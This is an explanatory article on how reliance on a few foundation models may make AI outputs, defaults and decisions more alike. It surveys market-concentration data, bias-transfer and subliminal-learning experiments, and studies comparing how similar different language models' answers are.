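# Foundation models and homogenisation: how a few general-purpose AI models standardise outputs and defaults

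## What is a foundation model, and what does homogenisation mean?

A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains once on a broad collection of data and that other people then adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the language models behind chatbots, but others work on images, speech, protein sequences or satellite data. Training a model from scratch is expensive and building on an existing one is much cheaper, so a very large number of products now use one of a few foundation models. For some years, researchers have asked whether this sharing makes the products, and the texts and decisions they produce, more alike. They usually call this effect homogenisation, but the word covers several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

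The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report by more than a hundred people at Stanford University. The report defines a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples were BERT, a language model from Google, GPT-3, a much larger one from OpenAI, and CLIP, which connects images with text. The EU's AI Act has since adopted nearly the same idea under the name "general-purpose AI model", which it defines, in a passage quoted in European Commission guidance, as a model that "displays significant generality" and can be built into a variety of downstream systems.

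*Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) recounts that the Stanford group chose the name after some weeks of debate and an internal tournament between candidates. The group thought "language model" was too narrow, and liked "foundation" because a foundation is laid first and is of little use until something is built on it. The computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik called large language models "castles in the air" because they had no grounding in perception and action, and in *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021) he disputed that they could be a template for all AI research. *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (Marcus and Davis, 2021) pointed out that the approach was older than the label and complained that the label implied a reliability the models lacked. Later progress has made much of the criticism about capability out of date. The two sides disagreed about reliability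 less than it seems, since Bommasani and Liang themselves described the existing foundations as shaky.

### Training, scale and adaptation

For a long time, the usual way to train a model was to pay people to label examples, such as marking a photograph as a dog or a review as negative. The cost of labelling limited how much data anyone could use. Self-supervised learning doesn't need these labels because the data already contains the answers. The training software hides part of a text, the model predicts the missing part, and the software compares the prediction with the original and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the right answer a little more likely next time. BERT learned by filling gaps in the middle of sentences, such as "I like ___ sprouts", while the GPT models learned to predict the next word from all the words before it. Bommasani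 and colleagues suggest that to predict words well across a broad enough collection of text, a model may have to learn skills as different as translation, judging sentiment and working out what a pronoun refers to.

Scale made the method powerful. The Stanford report attributes that scale to faster hardware (the throughput and memory of graphics processors had grown tenfold in four years), the Transformer, a network design that makes good use of that hardware, and far more training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2, and it could take on a new task from a description in plain language, an ability its developers had neither specifically trained for nor expected. The report calls this "emergence", which is its other main theme. More important here, few organisations can pay for such scale, and the report predicted that the barrier to entry would keep rising.

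Everyone else adapts an existing model. The simplest way is prompting, which means putting instructions or a few worked examples into the model's input without changing its parameters. Adding "TL;DR" to the end of an article, for instance, helps to get a summary. In fine-tuning, the user continues training the model on their own data and can change every parameter. Other methods fall between these two and need less computation than full fine-tuning. The simplest of them trains only the model's final layer and freezes the rest. Some of these methods have matched full fine-tuning while updating a thousand times fewer parameters. If a company sells access only through an interface that shows customers nothing but the model's outputs, they are limited to prompting and have the fewest ways to change how the developer set the model up.

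An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word, a picture or a place, arranged so that similar things get similar lists. Early word embeddings gave each word one fixed list, but later models compute the list from the word's context, so "bank" gets a different list in "river bank" than in "high street bank". Training a final layer on top of a frozen model amounts to training a small model on the frozen model's embeddings.

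Temperature is a setting that affects which word a language model writes next. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one of them. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the probabilities before the draw, and a high one evens them out. If three words have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1, those become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent at 0.5, and about 47, 33 and 19 per cent at 2.

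### From a shared algorithm to a shared model

Bommasani and colleagues describe the history of AI since the 1990s as one of growing homogenisation, in three steps. In the first, machine learning, programmers had an algorithm infer how to solve each task from examples instead of writing out the solution themselves, and one generic algorithm, such as logistic regression, could serve many applications. Experts in each field still had to turn raw data into useful features by hand. Around 2010, deep learning automated that work by learning features directly from pixels or text, and many applications could now share a network architecture. With foundation models, from about the end of 2018, applications came to share the trained model itself. Before 2019, self-supervised language modelling was one specialism among several in language research. Afterwards, using BERT was the norm, and by 2021 nearly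 all the leading language systems were adaptations of BERT or one of a few similar models.

The steps were less distinct than this account suggests. Malik notes that his group was already fine-tuning pretrained image networks in 2014, and "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" acknowledges that researchers had been reusing models trained on labelled data for at least a decade. Shared datasets had also been spreading the same mistakes across models. Models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, often relied on green grass in the background to recognise a cow.

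Still, the last step differs in kind from the others, because a trained model already contains what it learned from its training data, including associations that nobody chose and that its new owner may never look for. Logistic regression contains no information about the world until someone fits it to data, and an empty network architecture contains very little. Two companies that use the same trained model therefore share some assumptions about the world as well as a technique.

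### One word, several meanings

The Stanford report uses "homogenization" in two senses without clearly marking the change. In section 1.1 it means "the consolidation of methodologies for building machine learning systems", as engineers everywhere adopt the same methods and then the same models. In section 5.6, on the ethics of scale, it refers to the effect on individuals, who may repeatedly face the same arbitrary rejection or misclassification because many automated decisions depend on one model. Within a couple of months, Blodgett and Madaio (2021) noticed the difference and specified in a footnote to *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* which sense they meant. Section 5.6 also raises a concern that fits neither sense very well. It warns of a "culturally homogenizing force" that spreads one implicit perspective, often a socially dominant one, and cites an argument that BERT measures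 similarity in an Anglocentric way "by default".

Later writers have added meanings. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, a paper from October 2026, uses the word for a model whose range of outputs becomes less diverse, and treats this as a relative of "mode collapse", long familiar from image generators. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) includes converging outputs, processes and architectures in a single definition. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), one short passage headed "AI Homogenization" covers correlated decisions, less varied stories and a narrowing of scientific method. These may well be connected, but the connections need to be shown, and using one word for all of them makes it easy to assume the connections instead.

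It helps to give four things separate names.

Component sharing is the use of the same model, training data or method in many separate systems. A bank's help chat, a travel site's trip planner and a school's homework tutor might all run on one language model. The term describes only how systems are built, so systems that share a component may still behave differently.

Output homogeneity is similarity among the texts, images or answers that models produce, or that people produce with their help. For example, thirty people might ask a chatbot for a wedding toast and all get the same opening joke. How much this matters depends on which features are alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of AI and computer code, criticises earlier work for often treating surface similarity as evidence that ideas were converging. In code, conventions can become standard while the strategies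 for solving the problem stay varied, or the reverse.

Outcome homogenisation means that the same people get the same decision, often a wrong one, from many separate systems. The standard example is a job applicant whom every employer rejects because they all screen applications with similar software. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues introduced the term in this strict sense in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They measure it by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if each system's failures were independent. For example, if two employers each reject half of all applicants, we would expect a quarter to be rejected by both by chance. If both employers reject the same half, the measure is 2. Hiring managers who share a prejudice can produce the same result without software. A uniform rejection can also be fair, as when every law firm turns down an applicant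 who has not passed the bar exam. One possible cause of outcome homogenisation is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or closely related ones, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes that this makes systematic exclusion more likely.

A default is what a model produces when the user has left a choice open. If someone asks for that wedding toast without mentioning a country or a religion, the model writes one for a church wedding with a white dress. Unlike the other three, a default can matter in a single reply. It becomes a source of sameness when many people leave the same choice open, and the sameness can be hard to notice when the outputs differ in other ways. Thirty toasts with different jokes may all be written for a church wedding.

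### The argument and its weak points

With these distinctions in hand, the argument in the Stanford report is fairly easy to lay out.

1. A foundation model is useful for many tasks, so developers have a reason to build on an existing one.
2. When many systems rest on one model, an improvement to that model can benefit all of them.
3. By the same route, a flaw in the model passes to the systems that rest on it.

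Relying on a few models brings large gains but also creates single points of failure, so their developers owe more care than the makers of single-purpose models.

The first premise had already been observed by 2021, at least in language research. The other two largely depend on each other, because an adaptation thorough enough to remove an inherited flaw might also remove an inherited repair. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* states the third premise more firmly in some places than in others. The abstract says that all adapted models inherit the defects of the original. Section 1.1 says first that AI systems "might" inherit the same biases, then that all adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw. Section 5.6 limits the point to models that people reuse "with minimal adaptation" and calls for more research on whether uniform failures follow. The more careful version seems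 right, since tests by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues a year later found mixed results for shared foundation models, which depended on the method of adaptation.

The argument concludes that systems share flaws, which does not by itself mean that the same person will be turned away everywhere. Such outcome homogenisation would also require the shared flaws to affect the same individuals from one system to the next, and the 2022 paper treats that as a hypothesis to test.

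The Stanford paper adds a qualification: "Homogenization is not inevitable." Developers can deliberately widen the range of perspectives in their training data. They can also have a model write in different "personas" to get a broader range of sensible answers. The paper leaves open how to balance variety against usefulness to the individual user, who wants one good toast whether or not it resembles other people's. These remedies address a model's outputs, but they don't reduce component sharing, and the incentive to reuse components would remain.

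The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt raised a different objection. In his 2021 response, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, he agrees that emergence and homogenisation are the right two themes but argues that the report didn't go far enough, because they are worse in combination. Emergence means that new and possibly dangerous abilities can appear suddenly. Homogenisation makes the enormous shared datasets and models slow to change because so much depends on them, and he observes that even well-known harmful stereotypes had gone unfixed. He roughly estimated that a new capability took between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology. This bears on the second premise above. One repair may help everyone, but only if somebody can make it, and Steinhardt expected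 that by the time some problems became apparent, too much would already depend on the flawed model for anyone to start over.

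## How do a few models' flaws and defaults reach many downstream users?

Counts of how much depends on a few models differ a good deal because researchers count different things. They also cover open-weight models better than closed ones. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls or has licensed, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and train it further. These downloads leave public traces, but most use of closed models doesn't, so outsiders have to look at the products that rely on closed models or at the few marketplaces that publish their traffic.

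### How few models are there?

The *2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 prominent AI agents, products that carry out multi-step tasks for users. Nearly all of them rely on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Apart from those three companies and some Chinese developers, no developer in the index runs its own model, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. The index counts products, so an agent with a few thousand users counts as much as one with millions.

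Official figures are scarcer and less specific. In the Bank of England's survey of financial firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three outside suppliers made up 44 per cent of the model providers that firms reported. But this share covers every type of AI model, and foundation models accounted for only 17 per cent of the uses in the survey.

Traffic has been much more volatile on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the models process. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 per cent of those tokens in a week of January 2025, 62 per cent a year later and 23 per cent in a week of July 2026. Their share fell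 even though their own traffic grew nearly fortyfold, because total traffic grew more than a hundredfold. These figures don't measure shares of the whole market, since they exclude requests that companies send directly to providers such as OpenAI. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it, partly because it favours models that customers can't reach through an interface elsewhere.

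For open-weight models, most researchers count activity on Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish them. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count new derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one. The share based on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, when Meta's share was 11 per cent, down from a peak of 44. Lambert and Brand include only descendants of about 1,500 well-known language models, rely on uploaders to declare the parent model, and leave out derivatives with five downloads or fewer.

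Longpre and colleagues count downloads across the whole site instead, including image, speech and embedding models, and allow one download of a model per user per day. By that measure Qwen and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, together had 14 per cent in the year to August 2025. The two findings are compatible. Somebody who fine-tunes a language model today very probably starts from Qwen, but much of what people download from Hugging Face isn't a language model of that kind. Concentration on the site as a whole fell steeply after 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI had held between 40 and 60 per cent of downloads, and began to rise again in 2025. Even so, 2,875 of the 851,000 models in the study account for about half of all downloads. (Hugging Face (2026) has repeated this as 200 models, probably because the researchers sampled the 200 most popular models of each week.)

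Counts of the models derived from Qwen depend on the counting rule. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August figure of 151,448. In the same month, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000.

Many people use open-weight models by sending requests to a company that hosts them instead of downloading the models themselves. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that five model families received 87 per cent of such requests among the models it displayed. Requests were about as concentrated as if six or seven families had shared them equally.

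### Why supply concentrates

Training costs are the obvious reason so few companies build foundation models. Taboga quotes computing cost estimates of about $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek reported spending far less, about $5.6 million, on the base model behind R1, but that figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and later analyses cast doubt on its cost claims. Data is another reason. Google has its web index and YouTube, and any company with many customers also collects their conversations and corrections, which a newcomer can't easily buy.

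Convenience may matter more to customers than either. A company that has used one model for a year has saved conversations, connections to other software, and prompts and tests tuned to that model's behaviour. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured ability, but took less than 30 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025. In any given month, more than half of firms used a single model. Most of those that used several still concentrated over 90 per cent of their use on one, which looks more like trying out alternatives than relying on them.

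Some market trends work against reliance on a few models. Between January and December 2025, the number of models on the market rose from 253 to 651, the number of organisations making them from 43 to 85, and the number of companies hosting them from 27 to 90. Most of the new developers specialised in open models. A model typically held first place for only a few months, and none of the ten most-used models of December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. Some customers also move all their traffic at once. Taboga mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly did so, switching from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

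Price competition may not spread customers across more models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared different models and found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. Demirer and colleagues compared the prices that different hosts charged for the same model from day to day, and found that a 10 per cent cut was associated with slightly more than 10 per cent more use. The two studies used different methods, and Demirer and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of price from other causes. Still, it is plausible that customers readily change host to save money but are slower to change model. If so, competition among hosts could make a popular open model more dominant by lowering its price.

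At any one time, many users share a few models, but those models are soon replaced by others. When customers move to a newer model, a bad default may disappear or a new one may appear, without anyone downstream having chosen either change.

### One default, three routes

The wedding toast that assumes a church ceremony is a convenient default to follow from a popular model to its users.

The most direct route is a product that calls the model through an interface. Suppose a wedding-planning website offers a tool that writes toasts. When a customer types "a toast for my sister", the site's software adds standing instructions, sends both to the model's developer and displays the reply. The customer can override the model's default assumption about the ceremony by mentioning that it is Hindu. The site can change the default for all its customers by adding a sentence to its instructions, such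 as one telling the model to ask about the ceremony first. The developer can change the toasts on every site that uses the model at once by retraining it.

It is less clear whether any of them would notice. Couples who marry in church get a suitable toast. Many of the others will add to the text or edit it themselves, and the site's staff see nothing that looks like an error. It is also normal to leave settings alone, as busy developers do. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), a comparison of leading models on questions about robotics software, used the default settings for all of them and specified no parameters, which is reasonable in a comparison.

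The site also can't be sure that the default will stay the same. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members from banks, insurers and technology companies, including HSBC, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan, discussed how little firms may be able to see of a supplier's model design, performance changes and update schedule. They also discussed changes that suppliers make at short notice. If firms of that size have trouble seeing what changes, a wedding website is unlikely to manage it. Agents add another company between the model's developer and the business that uses the agent, and the AI Agent Index concludes that no single organisation is clearly responsible for the result.

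The site could instead download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on a few thousand of its customers' toasts. It could then change every parameter, and nobody else could update the model without its knowledge. But it wouldn't receive the original developer's fixes unless it started again from a newer version. If the toasts cover many kinds of wedding, the model will probably shift away from its default of a church wedding. If the toasts are mostly from church weddings and the site fine-tunes only for shorter sentences, there is little reason to expect that default to change.

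The site would have to test for the default or read about it to notice it before customers do, and documentation gets shorter with each generation of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and includes 147 models over five generations. On Hugging Face, a derivative's model card, the page that describes a model and its limits, is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them. Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents, and the changes are overwhelmingly towards English.

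Laufer and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. People who adapt a model therefore tend to change it in the same direction, so adaptation itself can make models more alike. But the researchers compared labels such as licence, language and task, so they can't tell whether the models' answers converge too.

Many users get open models from someone other than the people who trained them. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage models, for instance by compressing them to run on ordinary computers, accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. They also found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to about 39 per cent in 2025. Someone using a model five generations removed from the original may therefore have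 very little information for tracing an odd default to its source.

The last route is distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's outputs. A third company collects a hundred thousand toasts from the popular model and trains its own model on them. If nine in ten mention a church, the new model learns to mention one in most of its toasts. The company can detect this pattern by counting the word "church" in the texts, and it can remove or rewrite some of them before training. Its customers are less able to detect it, because they may not know whose outputs went into the model. According to Taboga, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. One of them, Moonshot AI, has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into its Kimi K3 model, and the accusations remain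 in dispute.

Taboga also gives a reason to think that distillation copies some things badly. Suppose that at each step of a task the imitating model has a small, independent chance, ε, of departing from what its teacher would have done. The chance of at least one departure in T steps is then 1 − (1 − ε)^T. If ε is 1 per cent, this is about 63 per cent over 100 steps. The imitator has not been trained to recover from a departure, because its training examples contain only situations that the teacher reached. This is a serious limit for an agent that works for hours, but it matters much less for a toast, which is a single short reply. Distillation may therefore carry defaults more reliably than skill at long tasks, though this is an inference from the argument and not a measured result.

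### Do flaws survive adaptation?

A flaw could pass downstream by these routes. Experiments testing whether it does began with classifiers, models that sort texts or images into categories, and their results are not all consistent.

An early result supports the idea that downstream models inherit traits from the model they are built on, or at least inherit bias reductions. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes fine-tuning a language model with an added objective that reduced a known bias, then replacing its final layer and fine-tuning the whole model again on a new task without trying to reduce bias. The researchers tested this on detecting hate speech, detecting toxic comments, guessing an occupation from a short biography, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. They concluded that the initial bias reduction could still help after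 the second round of training.

Steed and colleagues were more sceptical in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). They used two classification tasks to test the "bias transfer hypothesis", that a language model's biases carry over to classifiers fine-tuned from it. Reducing bias in the model before fine-tuning did little to make the finished classifier less discriminatory, and biases in the fine-tuning data explained its behaviour better. If these findings hold, both flaws in the original model and repairs to it matter less than the Stanford report suggests.

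In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found that fine-tuned models could inherit two kinds of bias. One was a misleading link between the task and a sensitive attribute (as when most pictures of cooks in a dataset show women), and the other was the underrepresentation of a group. But relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data could correct both, often with almost no loss of performance.

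These results are encouraging for a company that knows what to correct. The experimenters had chosen a bias in advance, could measure it, and had fine-tuning data directly relevant to it. But a company that fine-tunes a model to summarise contracts has no wedding toasts in its data and no reason to add any, and a company that only writes prompts changes no parameters. The experiments show that downstream users can often overwrite a flaw, not that they usually do. They also tested classifiers with a fixed set of answers, and it isn't obvious how far the results extend to open-ended chatbots.

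A model trained on another model's outputs may also pick up traits that those outputs never mention, an effect called "subliminal learning". Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design. The experimenters instruct one model, the teacher, to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then have it produce unrelated material, such as continuations of number sequences like "845, 778, 982". A second model, the student, trains only on the numbers. Afterwards it sometimes shows the trait too, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Counting the word "church" in training data would not protect against a default passed on this way.

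Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Another group later found it in a small model from Google. The effect did not appear when the teacher and the student came from different base models. The more developers start from the same base model, the more often a teacher and a student will match. But a common brand name isn't enough, since the Qwen family contains many separately trained models.

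The 2026 paper questions how general the effect is. It attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a cheap and popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that's right, the risk depends on how a developer trains the student as well as on where the data came from. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation is harder to check for the models in which the effect was most reliable. All these experiments also used a trait that the experimenters had deliberately made extreme, so they don't show whether a mild default, such as a preference for church weddings, would pass through unrelated data.

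### When a shared model disappears

A product that depends on a shared model can also stop working when the model does. The researchers in the robotics comparison chose their models from the top ten of a public leaderboard on 16 June 2025, but had to leave out a preview version of GPT-4.5 because OpenAI withdrew it. In July 2026 Moonshot AI temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its computing capacity. Both events were minor compared with what people usually mean by a single point of failure, and the researchers carried on with the remaining models. A company that had tuned its product to GPT-4.5, however, would have had to rewrite its instructions for another model and test everything again.

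Open weights give some protection. A copy that a company has already downloaded keeps working whatever the developer does, and more than 20 hosts offer some of the popular open models. Developers on OpenRouter can also name a backup model in case the first is unavailable. But a firm that sends over 90 per cent of its requests to one model has had little chance to learn how well its product works with another.

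A spare model also won't help much if it runs in the same data centre as the main one. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the top three cloud companies made up 73 per cent of all the cloud providers that firms reported, compared with 44 per cent for the top three model providers. Demirer and colleagues think even the interfaces that Anthropic and OpenAI run themselves probably use the major cloud companies' computers. Members of the Bank's consortium warned that shared dependencies could make AI systems fail together within and between firms, even when the underlying models differ.

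## How alike are the answers of different language models?

Dependence on a few models would matter less if those models gave different answers. Someone who wanted variety could switch models, and users as a group would get some variety because they don't all use the same one. Whether this works depends on how much a single model repeats itself when asked the same question many times ("intra-model repetition") and on how similar the answers of different companies' models are ("inter-model homogeneity"). Both terms come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025).

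A model can repeat the same answer and still differ from other models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name things in one word, usually eight times each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times, and neither is the usual answer. Someone who asks Fable 5 either question twice will get the same answer, but will probably get a different one from another model.

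### Measuring similarity

Most studies compare the answers' embeddings. They calculate the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They then average the similarities to get a score for the set. The main alternative is to sort the answers by idea and count the ideas.

Suppose that four requests for a metaphor about time produce these answers:

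1. Time is a river that carries us to the sea.
2. Time is a river, and it carries all of us seaward.
3. Nobody swims upstream against the hours.
4. Time is a thief that picks our pockets while we sleep.

If the third answer counts as a river, the answers contain two ideas. A plain count would give the same result for an even split, so researchers often calculate an effective number of ideas, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of answers that express each idea. Four different ideas give 4, an even split between two gives 2, and this set, with shares of three quarters and one quarter, gives about 1.75. Both measures ignore wording, so the third answer counts as no more original than the second, which nearly copies the first. Both also depend on someone's judgement that swimming upstream is the same idea as a river carrying us to the sea.

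Suppose the first two answers have a similarity of 0.95, the third has 0.8 with each of them, and the fourth, about the thief, has 0.7 with each of the others. The average is 0.775. If all four answers had different ideas and every pair had a similarity of 0.7, the average would be 0.7. So the average is only 0.075 higher for a set dominated by one idea than for a set with no repeated idea. The 0.7 is realistic, but I made up the other similarities.

 

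Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Such answers still share a topic, a language, a rough length and a chatbot's style, all of which raise the score.

Human readers confirm that embeddings are a rough guide to how similar two answers are. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. The correlation with ratings of form, such as length and the use of lists, was only 0.14 and not statistically significant. One pair scored 0.85 by embedding,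 yet the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from a study by Jiang and colleagues. They took requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to pick out the open-ended ones, which have many acceptable answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 requests. More than half are for creative writing, and others are for ideas, explanations or speculation.

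The researchers tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and report detailed results for 25, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, choosing each word from only the most likely options that together made up 90 per cent of the probability. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

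Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though that is less surprising because one company makes both.

The study's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models and saw two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained that team's answers from 43 models and had a language model label the metaphors. The river appeared in 90 per cent of answers, while weaving was one of many rare metaphors, at 3 per cent. Time was also an unusually favourable example for showing similarity,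 because the metaphors for it were among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, food and the internet.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more important criticism is that Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that, whoever wrote them. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that these pairs are only a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline". Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison, pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32 per cent of these also scored above 0.8. The corresponding figure in *Artificial Hivemind* is 61 per cent, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety.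 The models' answers are therefore more alike than a shared request alone would explain, but by much less than the contrast between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests.

Another of the original measurements is hard to interpret because it also lacks a human comparison. Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. That number would be one if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and about 22 if nothing in an answer depended on which model wrote it. Eight is between the two, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

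Jiang and colleagues also studied models that score answers. These include reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer and which developers use to train other models, and language models used as judges in tests. The team collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. Automated scores followed the average human rating less closely when the answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. Some of this is unavoidable, because there is little difference to detect between answers with nearly equal ratings. It would still be a problem if a reward model consistently scored one of two equally liked answers higher, since training would then push models towards that answer.

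### One-word answers

Parikh's study counts exact matches, which avoids the problems of embeddings. It uses 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", and models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees named, hammer 95 per cent of the tools and the Sahara 99 per cent of the deserts. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total, and in the median category the top answer made up 58 per cent. Virtues were the most varied, with honesty at 23 per cent. When asked to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time and the runner-up, "apple", about 5 per cent.

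Parikh scores each model by how often other models give the same answers. An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it, 2 bits if a quarter do, and one more bit for each further halving. (A small correction prevents an answer that no other model gave from scoring infinity.) The models' average scores run from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4, an outlier. The answers of the 87 models from major developers were slightly more concentrated than those of the whole group, so small and unusual models don't explain the agreement.

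Asking for one-word answers doesn't explain much of the similarity either. When Parikh dropped that instruction and took the first answer in each reply, oak still made up 95 per cent of the answers. Names were an exception. Models limited to one word most often chose Picasso as a painter, but without the limit they most often chose Vincent van Gogh, whose name is three words long.

### Compared with whom?

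If a question has one right answer, every model should give it, although models can also share mistakes. People also repeat themselves and each other. Anyone asked to write 50 metaphors about time would soon run out of new ideas, and a crowd would probably mention rivers fairly often, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. To show that models are unusually alike, a study needs to compare a population of models with a population of people doing the same task.

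*Artificial Hivemind* doesn't compare the models' answers with human ones, because people rated answers but didn't write any. Schaeffer and colleagues don't make this comparison either. They collected human answers to three requests in a pilot, but left them out because they suspected that most came from language models.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, come closest to the right comparison. They gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Test-takers listed unusual uses for a common object, such as a fork or a pair of trousers; built a chain of up to 20 words from a starting word, each prompted by the one before; and named ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. For the statistics, they used only seven models, each from a different developer, so that similarities between related models wouldn't exaggerate how alike models are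 in general. They measured variety as the average distance between different test-takers' answers, where 0 means identical in the embedding.

| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Word chain | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people. They scored slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on the word chain, so the difference between models and people appears only at the group level. The difference remained when Wenger and Kenett checked for the effect of writing style by keeping only one-word uses, with distances of 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people. Models from the same family were hardly more alike than models from different developers, with average distances of 0.441 for five Llama models and 0.445 for the unrelated ones. Switching companies would therefore probably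 add little variety. But the models were of the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation, and seven is a small sample.

Parikh's comparison with people includes much newer models. It uses published records of what people say when researchers ask them to name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that the two sources share, and the models tended to miss common second choices such as orange and tomato.

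It is fair to compare one model's repeated book reviews with reviews by many different people, even though a single reviewer would also be repetitive. If a thousand people ask the same chatbot for a review, its thousand answers take the place of reviews that a thousand people might have written. But this comparison can't show that different models agree with each other more than people do. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) makes a similar point about a study that compared one model's consistency across two runs with the agreement between two different people.

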